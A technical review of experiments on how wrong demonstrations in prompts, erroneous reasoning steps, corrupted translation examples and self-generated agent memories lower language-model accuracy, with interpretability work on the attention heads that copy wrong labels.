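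At 60% irrelevant noise, the TopK average was 9.96, compared with 31.19 at the same level of relevant noise, so irrelevant noise had removed almost all the benefit of the examples. With eight examples per prompt and 60% irrelevant noise, the averages for the two datasets were 3.7 for Random and 6.1 for TopK. Both are below the score without examples, so dropping the examples would have been better.

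### Longer answers

Exact match and BLEU do not suit open questions with long answers, so Gao and colleagues had GPT-4 grade answers from 0 to 10 on two chatbot benchmarks, MT-bench and Arena-Hard. They report that filtering the examples improved the grades, so wrong examples seem to harm long answers too. The size of the loss is harder to compare with the other results, because the grades also reflect style and completeness, which wrong examples may not affect.

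### Baselines up to 80% noise

Liang and colleagues tested unfiltered prompting with Llama-2-7B on NQ, WebQ, SCIQ and SQuAD. With TopK, the SCIQ score fell from 74.14 with no irrelevant noise to 67.18 at 20% noise, 51.78 at 40%, 36.95 at 60% and 18.56 at 80%. Over the same range, WebQ fell from 44.11 to 7.09, NQ from 17.40 to 5.33, and SQuAD from 34.47 to 17.63. At 80% noise, scores were higher with relevant noise than with irrelevant noise on all four datasets, at 48.22 on SCIQ, 14.48 on WebQ, 7.33 on NQ and 26.03 on SQuAD.

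Liang and colleagues' clean scores are 22 points lower on SQuAD and 14 points higher on WebQ than those of Gao and colleagues, even though both teams used a Llama-2-7B model and took the noise procedure from the same source. Liang and colleagues put the SQuAD question before the passage instead of after it, and for NQ they used 10,000 training examples and 500 test questions instead of 20,000 and 1,000. They do not state how many examples each prompt contained. The way scores change with the share of wrong examples is therefore more comparable between the two studies than the scores themselves.

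The two experiments mostly agree. Scores fall steadily as irrelevant noise increases, and relevant noise does less harm than irrelevant noise when it is common. At 20%, the two types do nearly equal harm on NQ and SQuAD. But WebQ was much more sensitive to relevant noise in the later experiment. With TopK at 60% relevant noise, it kept 48% of its clean score, compared with 63% in the earlier experiment.

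The later results also show more clearly that a better retriever can do harm. On SCIQ with clean labels, Random and TopK scored about the same, at 74.83 and 74.14. At 80% relevant noise, Random scored 56.38 and TopK 48.22. Gao and colleagues found no such gap on SCIQ at 60% relevant noise, so its size may depend on the prompt and the number of examples.

### Translation

Translation is a useful comparison because its outputs are whole sentences. Most of the studies corrupt the prompt examples directly, so the amount of error in each prompt is known exactly.

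*Multilingual Machine Translation with Large Language Models* (2023) gave XGLM, a multilingual model with 7.5 billion parameters, eight examples in which each sentence was paired with the translation of a different sentence. BLEU fell from 37.37 to 0.00 for German to English and from 26.49 to 0.00 for English to German. The wrong translations in the examples were real sentences, so showing the model the right kind of text was not enough to make it translate. The prompts joined each sentence to its translation with only an equals sign, so only the examples indicated that the task was translation.

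A second experiment reversed the translation direction of some or all of the eight examples. With four reversed, German-to-English BLEU was still above 35. With six reversed, it was 20.71 if the reversed examples came last and 30.49 if they came first. With all eight reversed, it was 3.42. This sudden fall resembles DeepSeek-R1's response to flipped sentiment labels. In both cases the wrong examples follow a consistent rule that competes with the correct one, and the model switches when one rule becomes dominant. The wrong answers in the question-answering experiments follow no shared rule, and scores fall more gradually.

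Raunak, Awadalla and Menezes (2023), in *Dissecting In-Context Learning of Translations in GPTs*, tested OpenAI's GPT-3 family with prompts that named the two languages. Swapping translations between examples lowered quality, and did so more as the number of examples rose from two to eight, but the models did not fail completely. Shuffling the words within the translations did more damage, reducing one GPT-3.5 model's automatic quality score from 34.21 to 25.45. Shuffling the words within the source sentences instead gave a score of 35.20. The tests used only 100 sentences per language pair, so small differences mean little, but shuffling the translations was more harmful than shuffling the source sentences in every model and language pair tested. This result justifies the focus on labels in research on noisy examples.

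Milder errors have less consistent effects. *An Empirical Study of In-context Learning in LLMs for Machine Translation* (Chitale, Gala and Dabre, 2024) tested six open models with about 7 billion parameters on examples in which 10% to 75% of the text was damaged by deleting characters or by splitting, repeating or reordering words. Damage to the translations generally hurt more than damage to the source sentences, and a clear instruction did not make up for bad examples. Yet Llama 2 7B, which belongs to the model family used in the main noise experiments, often translated better with damaged examples than with clean ones. The paper compares this to regularisation, which adds noise during training to keep a model from fitting its data too closely. A sentence with spelling errors is usually still a translation of its source, so the result does not show that false answers can help.

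A separate experiment tested false content with two examples that formed a chain. One translated a sentence into English, and the other translated that English sentence into a third language. The model then had to translate the original sentence directly into the third language. When the example's text in the third language was wrong, the BLOOM models and ALMA, a translation model built on Llama 2, often copied it.

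Errors near the end of the prompt do more damage than errors near the beginning. Chitale and colleagues found this for damaged text, *Multilingual Machine Translation with Large Language Models* for reversed examples, and *From Compression to Expression* (2025) for incorrect input-output pairs. The last study also found performance largely unaffected when up to 40% of the pairs were wrong, a far smaller loss than in the question-answering experiments. A rule shared by the correct pairs may explain this tolerance, as with DeepSeek-R1 in classification.

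A few bad examples among many good ones can matter less in translation. In *In-context Examples Selection for Machine Translation*, Agrawal, Zhou and colleagues (2022) prompted XGLM with 100 different training pairs, one at a time, and found that BLEU varied by up to 20 points. Noisy or unrelated pairs gave the worst results, but combining several random examples reduced the effect. The noise was whatever the dataset already contained, and most pairs were presumably usable, so extra examples diluted the bad ones. When 60% of the examples are noisy, adding more mostly adds errors.

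Some of the harm in these experiments may not come from errors. In *Exploring In-context Example Generation for Machine Translation* (2025), a fixed set of good translations unrelated to the query lowered a standard quality score by 21.6 points compared with no examples. Ten runs with different fixed pairs all did worse than the prompt without examples. The model often wrote abnormally long outputs and sometimes repeated the same text for different queries. A prompt with wrong labels may therefore score lower than one without examples for reasons other than the labels. Gao and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing noisy prompts with clean ones chosen by the same retriever.

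### Summarisation and newer models

Controlled experiments with wrong summaries in the prompt are hard to find. Chitale and colleagues leave generation tasks other than translation to future work. In summarisation, as in SQuAD and SCIQ, the source text contains what the model needs, which might limit the damage. But an example summary with an invented detail could also teach a model to invent details, and a score based on shared words would barely change as a result.

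Nobody seems to have directly repeated the noise experiments on current models either. The closest recent evidence is *When Context Misleads* (2026), which tests whether models follow a misleading rule suggested by the examples in the prompt or answer according to reality. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (2026) did best, giving the realistic answer 49.57% of the time and the misleading one 40.43% of the time. Of these two kinds of answer, it gave the realistic one 55.08% of the time, compared with 13.56% to 44.78% for the other leading models.

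In tests on Qwen3 base models, a family of open models from Alibaba, the examples were the main cause of unrealistic answers. Removing them restored more realistic answers than removing any other part of the prompt. Larger models were better at ordinary in-context learning but no better at resisting misleading rules.

These results make it unlikely that newer models are immune to wrong examples. They do not show how far a modern model's score on SCIQ would fall at 40% noise, because examples that together suggest a false rule mislead a model more than scattered mistakes do. A strong model may also be able to answer most SCIQ questions without the examples, in which case it would probably rely on them less.

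### What exact match and artificial noise can hide

Exact match can mark a correct answer wrong because of its form. One relevant wrong label in Liang and colleagues' experiments answers a question about a television series with the full sentence "Barney Stinson is the mother", while the correct label is just a name, "Tracy McConnell". A model that learned from the wrong label to write full sentences would score zero even when its facts were right. Some of the loss blamed on false content may therefore come from differences in length and style that ChatGPT-4 introduced when it wrote the wrong labels.

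The same score also does not distinguish between kinds of failure. The fall from 68.62 to 29.31 on SCIQ could include copied wrong labels, other made-up answers and correct answers in different words, in unknown proportions. A user would probably notice that "Earth" is wrong as the name for the smallest unit of life, but might well accept "tissues". Relevant noise lowers the score less than irrelevant noise, but the errors it causes are harder to spot, so the scores can understate its danger.

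The artificial noise has a similar bias. A quick check of the pool would catch a label taken from another task, yet noise of this kind produces the steepest curves in both papers. The mistakes most likely to survive in a real pool resemble relevant noise, so the relevant-noise scores are the better guide for a pool that someone has already looked over.

The "clean" pools also contain errors. In WebQ, the label for a question about where the Redskins football team is from is the team's name, "Washington Redskins". The label for a question about the Oregon Ducks' football schedule is "University of Oregon". The true share of wrong labels is therefore somewhat higher than the stated noise ratio, and the scores at 0% noise understate what a fully correct pool could achieve. The test answers come from the same dataset, so a model can also lose points on WebQ for answering correctly.

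## Experiments on longer tasks: reasoning steps, long prompts and agents that reuse their own work

In the experiments on short answers, the researchers created each wrong example by giving it a wrong label. Longer tasks allow errors to enter in more ways. An example can reach the right answer through bad reasoning, a few wrong examples can be mixed in with hundreds of good ones, and a model can read back its own mistakes. The last case matters most for agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out a task over many steps, because many agents store their past work and use it as examples.

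The studies of reasoning steps, long prompts and agent memory below test the effect of wrong demonstrations. Two studies of long multi-turn tasks instead test the effect of wrong history, meaning errors in the model's earlier answers within the same task, which are not presented as examples to follow.

### Bad reasoning steps with a correct answer

In chain-of-thought prompting, each demonstration includes a rationale, a series of steps leading from the question to the answer. In *Can Language Models Perform Robust Reasoning in Chain-of-thought Prompting with Noisy Rationales?*, Zhou, Tao and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when some of these steps are bad. Their dataset, NoRa, has 26,391 questions of three kinds: addition in base 9 or base 11, translation of commands such as "turn around right" into sequences of actions, and puzzles about family relations.

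Every question and final answer in the demonstrations stays correct. The noise consists of extra reasoning steps inserted between the correct ones. An irrelevant step is true but unrelated to the problem, such as a remark about the number of oceans in the middle of an addition. An inaccurate step is about the problem but wrong, such as 5 + 5 = 10 in base 9, where the correct sum is 11.

The noise ratio here is the number of bad steps inserted relative to the number of correct ones, so it can't be compared with the share of wrong labels in a pool. A base-9 rationale has eight correct steps, and noise ratios of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8 add two, four and six bad ones. Even at the highest ratio, only 6 of the 14 steps are bad. But the noise affects every demonstration, so the prompt usually contains no clean rationale.

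The main tests used GPT-3.5 in its version of June 2023, with three demonstrations per prompt. The table gives its accuracy in percent.

| Task | No examples | Clean | Irrelevant steps (0.3 / 0.5 / 0.8) | Inaccurate steps (0.3 / 0.5 / 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base-9 addition | 7.2 | 46.4 | 39.3 / 30.3 / 26.6 | 23.2 / 10.1 / 6.0 |
| Base-11 addition | 5.5 | 23.9 | 19.1 / 13.6 / 10.7 | 14.0 / 6.7 / 3.6 |
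| Commands, same length | 8.8 | 32.7 | 28.1 / 25.1 / 23.0 | 29.1 / 26.1 / 22.7 |
| Commands, longer | 0.0 | 9.2 | 6.3 / 7.2 / 6.0 | 7.0 / 6.8 / 6.0 |
| Family relations | 40.0 | 45.7 | 44.3 / 42.3 / 41.4 | 36.7 / 33.4 / 28.3 |

Inaccurate steps did much more damage than irrelevant ones in arithmetic and on family relations, and about the same damage on commands. In the short-answer experiments, by contrast, unrelated labels did more harm than plausible ones. This is probably because an unrelated label replaces the right answer, while an irrelevant step in NoRa is added to a full correct derivation. An inaccurate step also leaves the derivation intact, but it looks like part of the method, and a model that writes a similar step into its own working will probably get the sum wrong.

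The model still scored higher with noisy examples than with none in 25 of the 30 noisy conditions. The advantage is clearest on the command tasks, where the model has to learn the output notation from the examples. All five exceptions involve inaccurate steps, at the highest noise level in both kinds of addition and at every level on family relations. Clean examples had raised the family-relations score by less than six points, so even mild noise cancelled the gain.

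More examples usually helped, even when they were noisy. In base-9 addition, going from one example to five raised accuracy from 24.8% to 50.5% with clean rationales and from 17.5% to 25.6% at the lowest level of inaccurate noise. In base-11 addition, accuracy rose from 7.7% to 16.1% at the highest level of irrelevant noise. But with heavy inaccurate noise in base-9 addition, accuracy fell from 11.3% to 5.7%, a reversal like the one in question answering with unrelated labels.

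Inspired by Min and colleagues' work on random labels, Zhou and colleagues also swapped parts among the three demonstrations. When they gave each base-9 question the rationale from another, accuracy was 34.5%, well above the 23.2% for the mildest inaccurate noise. A correct rationale for a different question still shows a valid method. They conclude that swapped examples are better than none. This holds for four of the five tasks, but on family relations the swapped versions scored 38.7% to 39.8%, just under the 40.0% without examples.

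The other models in the study were also from 2023 and early 2024. Gemini Pro scored 88.0% on base-9 addition with clean examples and lost 66.8 points at the middle level of inaccurate noise. Llama-2-70B lost at most 2.2 points on any task, but it had gained little from clean examples, scoring only 4.9% on base-9 addition.

Simple remedies gave only limited protection. Self-consistency, which samples several answers and keeps the most common one, raised base-9 accuracy with clean examples from 46.4% to 61.5%, but accuracy was only 7.5% at the highest level of inaccurate noise. All the sampled answers come from the same bad prompt, so they tend to share its errors. Having the model review and correct its own answers lowered accuracy, to 24.3% with clean examples.

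Less random sampling often raised accuracy, with noisy examples as well as clean ones. In base-9 addition, lowering the temperature, which controls randomness, from 1 to 0 raised accuracy to 61.0% with clean examples and by eight points at the lowest level of inaccurate noise. At the highest level, accuracy stayed at 5.0%.

### Prompts with dozens or hundreds of examples

Newer models accept prompts long enough for hundreds of demonstrations. A prompt that long nearly always has about the same noise ratio as the pool, so wrong examples seldom outnumber correct ones unless they also do so in the pool. At a noise ratio of 40%, for example, wrong examples outnumber correct ones in 18% of prompts with four examples, but in only about 4% of prompts with 64.

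Baek and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting In-Context Learning with Long Context Language Models*, studied such prompts with Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 70B. To create noise, they replaced the outputs of some demonstrations with outputs from other demonstrations chosen at random, so each wrong output was a real output of the right kind paired with the wrong input.

Performance stayed close to its noise-free level when fewer than about 25% of the examples were wrong, and clearly declined above that. Translation from English into languages with little training data, such as Bemba and Ewe, suffered most. Baek and colleagues suggest that the models depend more on the examples in these languages because they know them less well. A model that already translates well into Spanish can largely ignore a mismatched pair, but the prompt may be one of the model's few sources of Bemba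 vocabulary.

The 25% figure summarizes a broad pattern in plotted curves, and other tasks can suffer at lower noise levels. In *Context Parametrization with Compositional Adapters*, Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder (2025) gave Llama-3.1-8B 16 demonstrations from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering dozens of school and university subjects. Accuracy fell from 66.5% to 62.1% when they replaced two of the labels with wrong ones (12.5% noise), and to 58.7% when they replaced four (25%).

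The same model scored 64.2% with only four clean demonstrations. Adding 12 more clean demonstrations raised the score by 2.3 points, and mislabeling two of the 16 lowered it by more than that. The size of that drop is uncertain because the paper reports the score for 16 clean demonstrations as 66.5% in some tables and 64.2% in others. The drop at 25% noise is large with either figure.

Contradictory examples did about as much harm as examples that were simply wrong. In another test, four inputs each appeared twice in the prompt, once with the right label and once with a wrong one, and accuracy was 57.9%. Nothing in the prompt showed which label was correct.

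MMLU may have been more sensitive because the model was smaller, there were fewer examples, or the correct examples, unlike translation pairs, did not all share a rule. The MMLU test is also multiple choice, so it provides little evidence of how much wrong examples would degrade free text.

Long prompts can reduce performance even when the examples contain no errors. Baek and colleagues filled more and more of the prompt length that a model accepts, repeating examples when they ran out of new ones. Performance generally began to fall once the examples took up more than a quarter of that length. Adding examples to dilute a few bad ones therefore helps only until the prompt gets too long.

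The same study tested examples written by a model. Gemini 1.5 Pro generated 3,000 new demonstrations for each task and rated them by comparison with real ones, and the researchers kept the higher-rated half. On the reasoning tasks, the average score was 0.650 with real examples alone, 0.666 with unfiltered synthetic examples added, and 0.696 with filtered ones added. Synthetic examples without real ones scored 0.611. A model's own output can thus be useful as demonstrations when it is filtered and combined with real examples. The agents described below often lack one or both of these safeguards.

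### A model's own errors in a long task

In a long task, each answer a model gives becomes part of the text it uses to produce the next one. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether earlier wrong answers cause further mistakes. Its task is so simple that neither knowledge nor planning should matter. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common words. At every turn, the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total.

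Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would have about a 50% chance of completing 69 turns without a mistake, since 0.99 to the power of 69 is about 0.5. For Qwen3-32B, the best of the models with up to 32 billion parameters, that chance fell below 50% within 15 turns. Accuracy on single turns also declined as the task went on.

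This decline could come from the growing length of the text or from the errors in it. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors and measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong. For example, if the history gives 50 where the true total is 57, and the next word is worth 8, then 58 counts as correct. The arithmetic alone therefore does not make a turn count as wrong because of an earlier error.

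Even with an error-free history, the smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so length did some harm. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors in the history rose, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. The prompt also contained correct worked examples of the task, but they did not prevent this effect.

Larger models were much better at handling long tasks, but not at handling errors in their history. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and a 235-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 were almost perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, but their accuracy fell steadily as the injected error rate rose. Sinha and colleagues suggest that in-context learning and self-conditioning both come from the same tendency to continue patterns, and that larger models are better at continuing them.

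A technical difficulty in the study supports this view. When the researchers asked models to reason step by step but left the earlier reasoning out of the history, the models soon stopped reasoning despite the instruction. They copied the form of their past answers, as models do with demonstrations.

Thinking mode, in which a model trained with reinforcement learning writes private reasoning before each answer, removed the effect. Qwen3's accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong, possibly because its reasoning did not refer back to those answers. Ordinary step-by-step reasoning, without this training, did not remove the effect in Gemma 3 models.

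A reasoning model can still follow wrong demonstrations. DeepSeek-R1 adopted reversed sentiment labels when the examples were its only guide to the task. In the running-total task, by contrast, the instructions define the right answer and the dictionary supplies every number, so the model can ignore its past answers without losing any information it needs.

Sinha and colleagues also tried two simpler remedies. They first prompted the model to check its previous total and recalculate it if necessary. This helped Gemma 3 models in the early turns, but the checks filled the available prompt length sooner, and accuracy then collapsed. The Qwen3 thinking models gained almost nothing and sometimes made new arithmetic mistakes while checking. The researchers then tried showing the model only its most recent turns, and Gemma3-12B did better the shorter this window was. However, calculating the running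 total requires only the last answer and the next word, while many real tasks depend on information from much earlier.

Shortening the history also cannot remove an error from the last answer. Serval (2026) studied this case in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, using Qwen3-8B in non-thinking mode. The model processed a list of records and wrote a count that went up by one each time. It never miscounted in 8,000 undisturbed steps. After about 100 steps, Serval raised one count in the history by ten. In all 20 runs, the model continued counting from the wrong number and never corrected it.

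In a second set of runs, a reminder of the true count appeared before every later message, and all 20 runs returned to the correct count within two steps. The reminder came from outside the model and was always accurate. The test did not show whether a single reminder would be enough.

The two experiments show different kinds of damage. In Serval's test, the model adds one correctly at every step, but the error persists because each count starts from the previous one. Sinha and colleagues would score all these steps as correct. They measured new errors, which become more likely when the history already contains errors.

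Similar patterns occur in more realistic tasks, although the evidence is weaker. Sinha and colleagues read annotated records of failed agent runs on three benchmarks. They estimated that the failure resembled self-conditioning in about 20% of cases on GAIA, which tests general assistants, 33% on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and 48% on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text form. Typically, the agent repeated an unsuccessful action or reworded a failed search. These estimates are judgements based on reading the records, and an agent may also repeat an action because it cannot find a better one.

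### Agents that store their own runs as examples

Many agents keep a memory of past tasks and what they did on each. When a new task arrives, the agent retrieves the most similar old ones and puts them into the prompt as demonstrations. This is the TopK method, except that the agent writes the labels itself, so a wrong run becomes a wrong demonstration if the agent retrieves it.

In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested this with three agents, mostly running on GPT-4o-mini. EHRAgent writes code to answer questions about hospital records and retrieves four past runs for each question. AgentDriver predicts the path of a car and retrieves one. CIC-IoT Agent identifies types of network attack and retrieves three. Each began with a memory of 100 or 180 examples, then worked through 1,200 to about 2,400 tasks.

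The researchers compared four rules for adding runs to memory. The first added nothing to the starting examples. The second stored every run. The third stored a run if a language model judged it good. The fourth stored a run only if it agreed with the correct answer, as a stand-in for careful human review. The table gives each agent's success rate in percent, with the final number of stored examples in brackets.

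| What enters memory | EHRAgent | AgentDriver | CIC-IoT Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16.9 (100) | 40.5 (180) | 60.3 (100) |
| Every run | 13.0 (2,411) | 32.5 (2,125) | 60.0 (1,300) |
| Runs that a model approves | 31.4 (1,881) | 37.0 (1,161) | 60.7 (1,083) |
| Runs that match the correct answer | 38.9 (1,012) | 50.9 (1,178) | 63.3 (860) |

EHRAgent and AgentDriver did worse when they stored every run than when they stored nothing new, while CIC-IoT Agent did almost the same. The success rates give a rough estimate of each memory's noise ratio. EHRAgent failed on 87% of its tasks when it stored every run, so if its 100 starting examples were correct, about 83% of its final memory was wrong. The same calculation gives about 62% for AgentDriver and 37% for CIC-IoT Agent. The two agents whose memories were mostly wrong lost about a fifth or slightly more of their original success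 rate, and the third lost almost nothing. Three agents with such different tasks cannot establish a threshold, but the results fit the pattern in the earlier experiments.

A large, mostly wrong memory sometimes worked better than a small correct one. When a model judged which runs to store, EHRAgent added about 1,780 runs but succeeded on only about 750 tasks, so more than 1,000 of its 1,881 stored examples must have been wrong. Its success rate was still nearly twice that with the starting examples alone. A larger memory is more likely to contain a close match for a new question, and a program with one mistake may still show which tables to use and how to query them. Relevant noise had a similarly mild effect on GeoQuery.

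The agents' outputs depended heavily on the stored runs they retrieved. The more a new task resembled a stored one, the more the agent's output resembled the stored output. Xiong and colleagues call this experience-following and also found it with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. It helps when the stored run is right, but carries the error into the new task when the run is wrong.

To measure the effect of this spread, they also ran AgentDriver with an error-free version of each memory, in which the agent retrieved the same past tasks but with the correct paths instead of its own predictions. Success rates were lower with the agent's own outputs from the start. The gap widened when the agent stored everything and when it stored only runs that a model approved. It narrowed under the strict rule, and after about 2,000 tasks the agent did slightly better with its own approved outputs than with the correct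 paths. Noise in the starting examples caused a rapid drop in success within 500 tasks, even when the memory never changed.

The strict rule requires the correct answers, which an agent in real use would not have. The results in the bottom row of the table are therefore closer to an upper limit than to what an automatic check would achieve.

### How an agent sets its own noise ratio

In the earlier experiments, the researchers fixed the noise ratio in advance. In an agent's memory it depends on how often the agent fails, which depends in turn on the noise in its examples. A simple model shows how this feedback works. Suppose that the agent fails on a share a of tasks when its memory is entirely correct, and that its failure rate e rises by b points for every point of noise r in memory:

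$$e = a + b\,r$$

If the agent stores every run, new records are wrong at the rate e, and the noise ratio of the memory drifts towards the point at which r equals e. If b is below 1, that point is

$$r^{*} = \frac{a}{1-b}$$

With a = 30% and b = 0.5, 60% of the memory ends up wrong, and learning from its own work doubles the agent's failure rate from 30% to 60%. With b = 0.2, the agent depends less on its examples, and only 37.5% of the memory ends up wrong.

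An imperfect check on what enters the memory can help a lot. If a judge admits 90% of correct runs and 30% of wrong ones, the noise ratio in the example with b = 0.5 settles at about 17% and the failure rate at about 39%. Rejecting a wrong run keeps it out of the memory and also prevents some later failures, which would have produced more wrong records.

In real agents, failures will not rise linearly with the share of wrong examples. If they rise steeply once most examples are wrong, as DeepSeek-R1's did in the sentiment experiment, a memory may settle at either a low or a high noise ratio, depending on its starting examples. Errors will probably also cluster, because an agent tends to fail repeatedly on the same kind of task. For a difficult task, the most similar stored runs are therefore more likely than average to be failures. A memory's average noise ratio can then look acceptable even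 though most examples for the hardest tasks are wrong.

The feedback also makes agreement between records a less reliable check on a memory. Independent annotators who make unrelated mistakes seldom agree on the same wrong answer. But when an agent copies an earlier error, the two records match because one was copied from the other, so their agreement is not evidence that they are right.

### Removing or correcting a wrong lesson

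An agent can also look for bad examples after storing them. Xiong and colleagues tested a rule that deletes an example once the agent has used it several times with poor average results. When results were checked against correct answers, deletion raised the success rate from 38.9% to 42.7% for EHRAgent and from 63.3% to 67.7% for CIC-IoT Agent. When a language model judged the results, deletion lowered CIC-IoT Agent's success rate from 60.7% to 53.1%, perhaps partly because the model's judgments sometimes led to useful examples being deleted.

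Deletion is harder when an agent stores lessons as well as runs. Some agents summarise their experience in general rules, which take up less space in a prompt and apply to more tasks. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe how a mistaken rule can return after it is deleted. When the agent follows the rule, its actions enter the record of the run. The agent later draws new lessons from that record and may arrive at the same mistaken rule again, which the researchers call error reproduction. Deleting the first rule leaves the affected records and any later rules in place.

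They tested three recent open models with several kinds of memory on ALFWorld, WebShop and ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science experiments. Each agent updated its memory over ten rounds and then attempted new tasks. Averaged over the nine combinations of model and benchmark, success was 40.6% without memory, 53.5% with stored runs, 49.0% with stored rules and 49.3% with both. Stored rules were better than no memory, but adding them to stored runs lowered the average.

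The results varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. With Llama-4-Scout on ScienceWorld, adding rules to stored runs lowered the success rate from 20.0% to 7.2%, below the 9.4% without memory. With Gemma-4-31B on the same benchmark, it raised the success rate from 51.7% to 56.3%. A stronger model may write better rules or be better at ignoring bad ones.

Wang and colleagues propose a design called Anti-Persistence, which keeps records of runs and their outcomes but no rules. For each new task, the agent either uses similar runs directly or writes guidance from them and discards it afterwards. Average success was 59.9%, the highest of the designs they compared. The design also learns which kind of guidance to use for each task, so its advantage does not come only from discarding rules. The comparison also does not prove that errors reproduce themselves in the way described.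 Later rules were associated with earlier ones, which fits the researchers' account but could also happen if the agent made the same mistake independently each time.

One of the four modes in Anti-Persistence turns failed runs into warnings, with a successful run for contrast if one is available. The prompt then presents a stored failure as something to avoid rather than as an example to follow. This requires a way to tell that the run failed. The benchmarks provide that feedback after each attempt, but an agent that answers questions about hospital records may never receive it.

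Correcting an error can work when deleting it does not. In the counting experiment, deleting the altered line after a few more steps would have changed little, because every later line already carried the wrong number. A statement of the true count fixed the error within two steps. Once other records depend on a stored mistake, it may likewise be necessary to add a correct statement as well as remove the original. Serval's reminder was short, exact and present before every message, but there seems to be no comparable test for a mistaken rule in an agent's memory. The MMLU test with contradictory labels suggests that adding the right version next to the wrong one may not be enough unless the prompt also indicates which is correct.

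## Experiments on causes: why a model copies a wrong example

Wrong examples could lower a model's scores by stopping it from working out the right answer, or the model could work out the right answer and still write the wrong one from the prompt. Researchers have tried to tell these explanations apart by reading a model's predictions partway through its computation and by changing one feature of the examples at a time. Most of this work uses classification, where the answer comes from a fixed list.

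### Predictions at intermediate layers

Almost all the models in these studies are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to the current one, and an MLP, a small network that works on each token separately. Both add their results to a running vector for each token. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token.

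A method called the logit lens applies this last conversion at an earlier layer:

$$p_\ell = \text{softmax}\big(W_U \cdot \text{LayerNorm}(h_\ell)\big)$$

Here h is the running vector after layer ℓ. LayerNorm rescales it, the matrix W_U turns it into one score per token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result is roughly the prediction the model would make if it stopped after layer ℓ.

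Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, applied this method to 11 models on 14 classification datasets. They compared correct examples with examples whose labels they had shifted so that all inputs of one class had the same wrong label. With 40 examples in the prompt, GPT-J's accuracy was 28 points lower with shifted labels than with correct ones. On datasets with more than two classes, GPT-J also became twice as likely to choose the shifted label, so it was following the wrong examples and not just guessing.

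In the early layers, predictions were about equally accurate with correct and wrong examples. The two accuracies then diverged sharply at what the researchers call the critical layer. In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, this happened between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets. In Llama-2-7B, which has 32 layers, it happened between layers 13 and 17. After that, accuracy rose with correct examples and fell with wrong ones. With wrong examples, GPT-J's predictions after layer 16 were more accurate than its final ones on all but one dataset, and Llama-2-7B's predictions after layer 19 were more accurate than its final ones on all 14 datasets.

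These results suggest that the model often favours the right answer before the wrong examples take effect. This seems to depend on what the label words mean. When Halawi and colleagues replaced "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B" in a sentiment task, intermediate predictions were no better than chance.

### Attention heads that copy wrong labels

To find the cause of the divergence, the researchers zeroed the outputs of either the attention heads or the MLPs in the later layers. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

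| Model | Wrong labels: full model | Wrong labels: no late heads | Wrong labels: no late MLPs | Correct labels: full model | Correct labels: no late heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 42.0 | 46.1 | 42.9 | 54.2 | 54.1 |
| GPT-J | 37.4 | 47.6 | 38.0 | 65.5 | 64.5 |
| GPT-NeoX | 45.2 | 44.4 | 44.8 | 61.7 | 60.9 |

When the examples in the prompt had wrong labels, removing the late attention heads raised GPT-J's accuracy by 10 points, while removing the late MLPs made almost no difference. Neither change improved GPT-NeoX's accuracy, so the evidence that the late heads contribute to the errors comes mainly from GPT-J.

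Earlier research had identified induction heads, which continue repeated patterns. After the sequence A B ... A, they make B more likely. Halawi and colleagues looked for a related type, which they call false induction heads. These heads attend to the labels of earlier inputs from the same class as the new input and make those labels more likely. For example, if the prompt labels tomato, garlic and kale as "sport", the heads make "sport" a more likely label for "beet".

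On a toy dataset, five heads in GPT-J, about 1% of the total, fitted this description best. Removing them reduced the accuracy gap between correct and wrong examples by an average of 38.9%, with little loss of accuracy when the examples were correct. Removing five random heads barely helped. At that average, GPT-J's 28-point gap would shrink to about 17 points, so most of the harm remained. When only half the labels were wrong, removing the five heads reduced the gap by just 15%.

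Liu tested prompts in which every example had the same label. In Pythia-1B, setting the heads that most strongly promoted that label to zero did not restore the right answer, and it reduced accuracy on balanced prompts. Replacing the outputs of four heads with their outputs from a balanced prompt restored 88% of the lost probability. The heads seem to pass on whatever labels the prompt contains, so removing them also removes correct information.

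In *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026) studied tasks that a model can solve only by using the examples in the prompt. In one task, the model must infer which arithmetic operation the examples use. One wrong example in a prompt of up to eight lowered accuracy by 16 points on average and by as much as 58. In Qwen3-4B, 81% of the answers that changed from right to wrong used the wrong example's operation. Both the correct and the wrong operation were detectable in the middle layers, but the model's prediction formed only in the late layers.

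The four models in this study had at most 8 billion parameters, and they were much easier to mislead than DeepSeek-R1, which mostly ignored wrong sentiment labels when they were a quarter of the total. Switching off the five to ten most affected heads improved accuracy by up to 11% in relative terms in Llama-3.2-3B, but by only about 2% in Qwen3-4B.

### The same mechanisms do useful work

A more detailed study, *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026), suggests why it is hard to remove only the harmful copying. It traces how three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters classify sentences when the labels are arbitrary words such as "foo" and "bar". In the middle layers, about 20 heads store the class of each example sentence at the position of its label. When the model reaches the new sentence, about 90 heads in the upper layers compare its class with the stored ones and copy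 the labels where the classes match.

This process doesn't check whether a label is right. In one test with six examples, Gao and Gao replaced one sentence with a sentence of the other class but kept its label, which made that example inconsistent with the rest. On average, this multiplied the odds of the wrong answer by about 18. Replacing the sentence with another of the same class had almost no effect.

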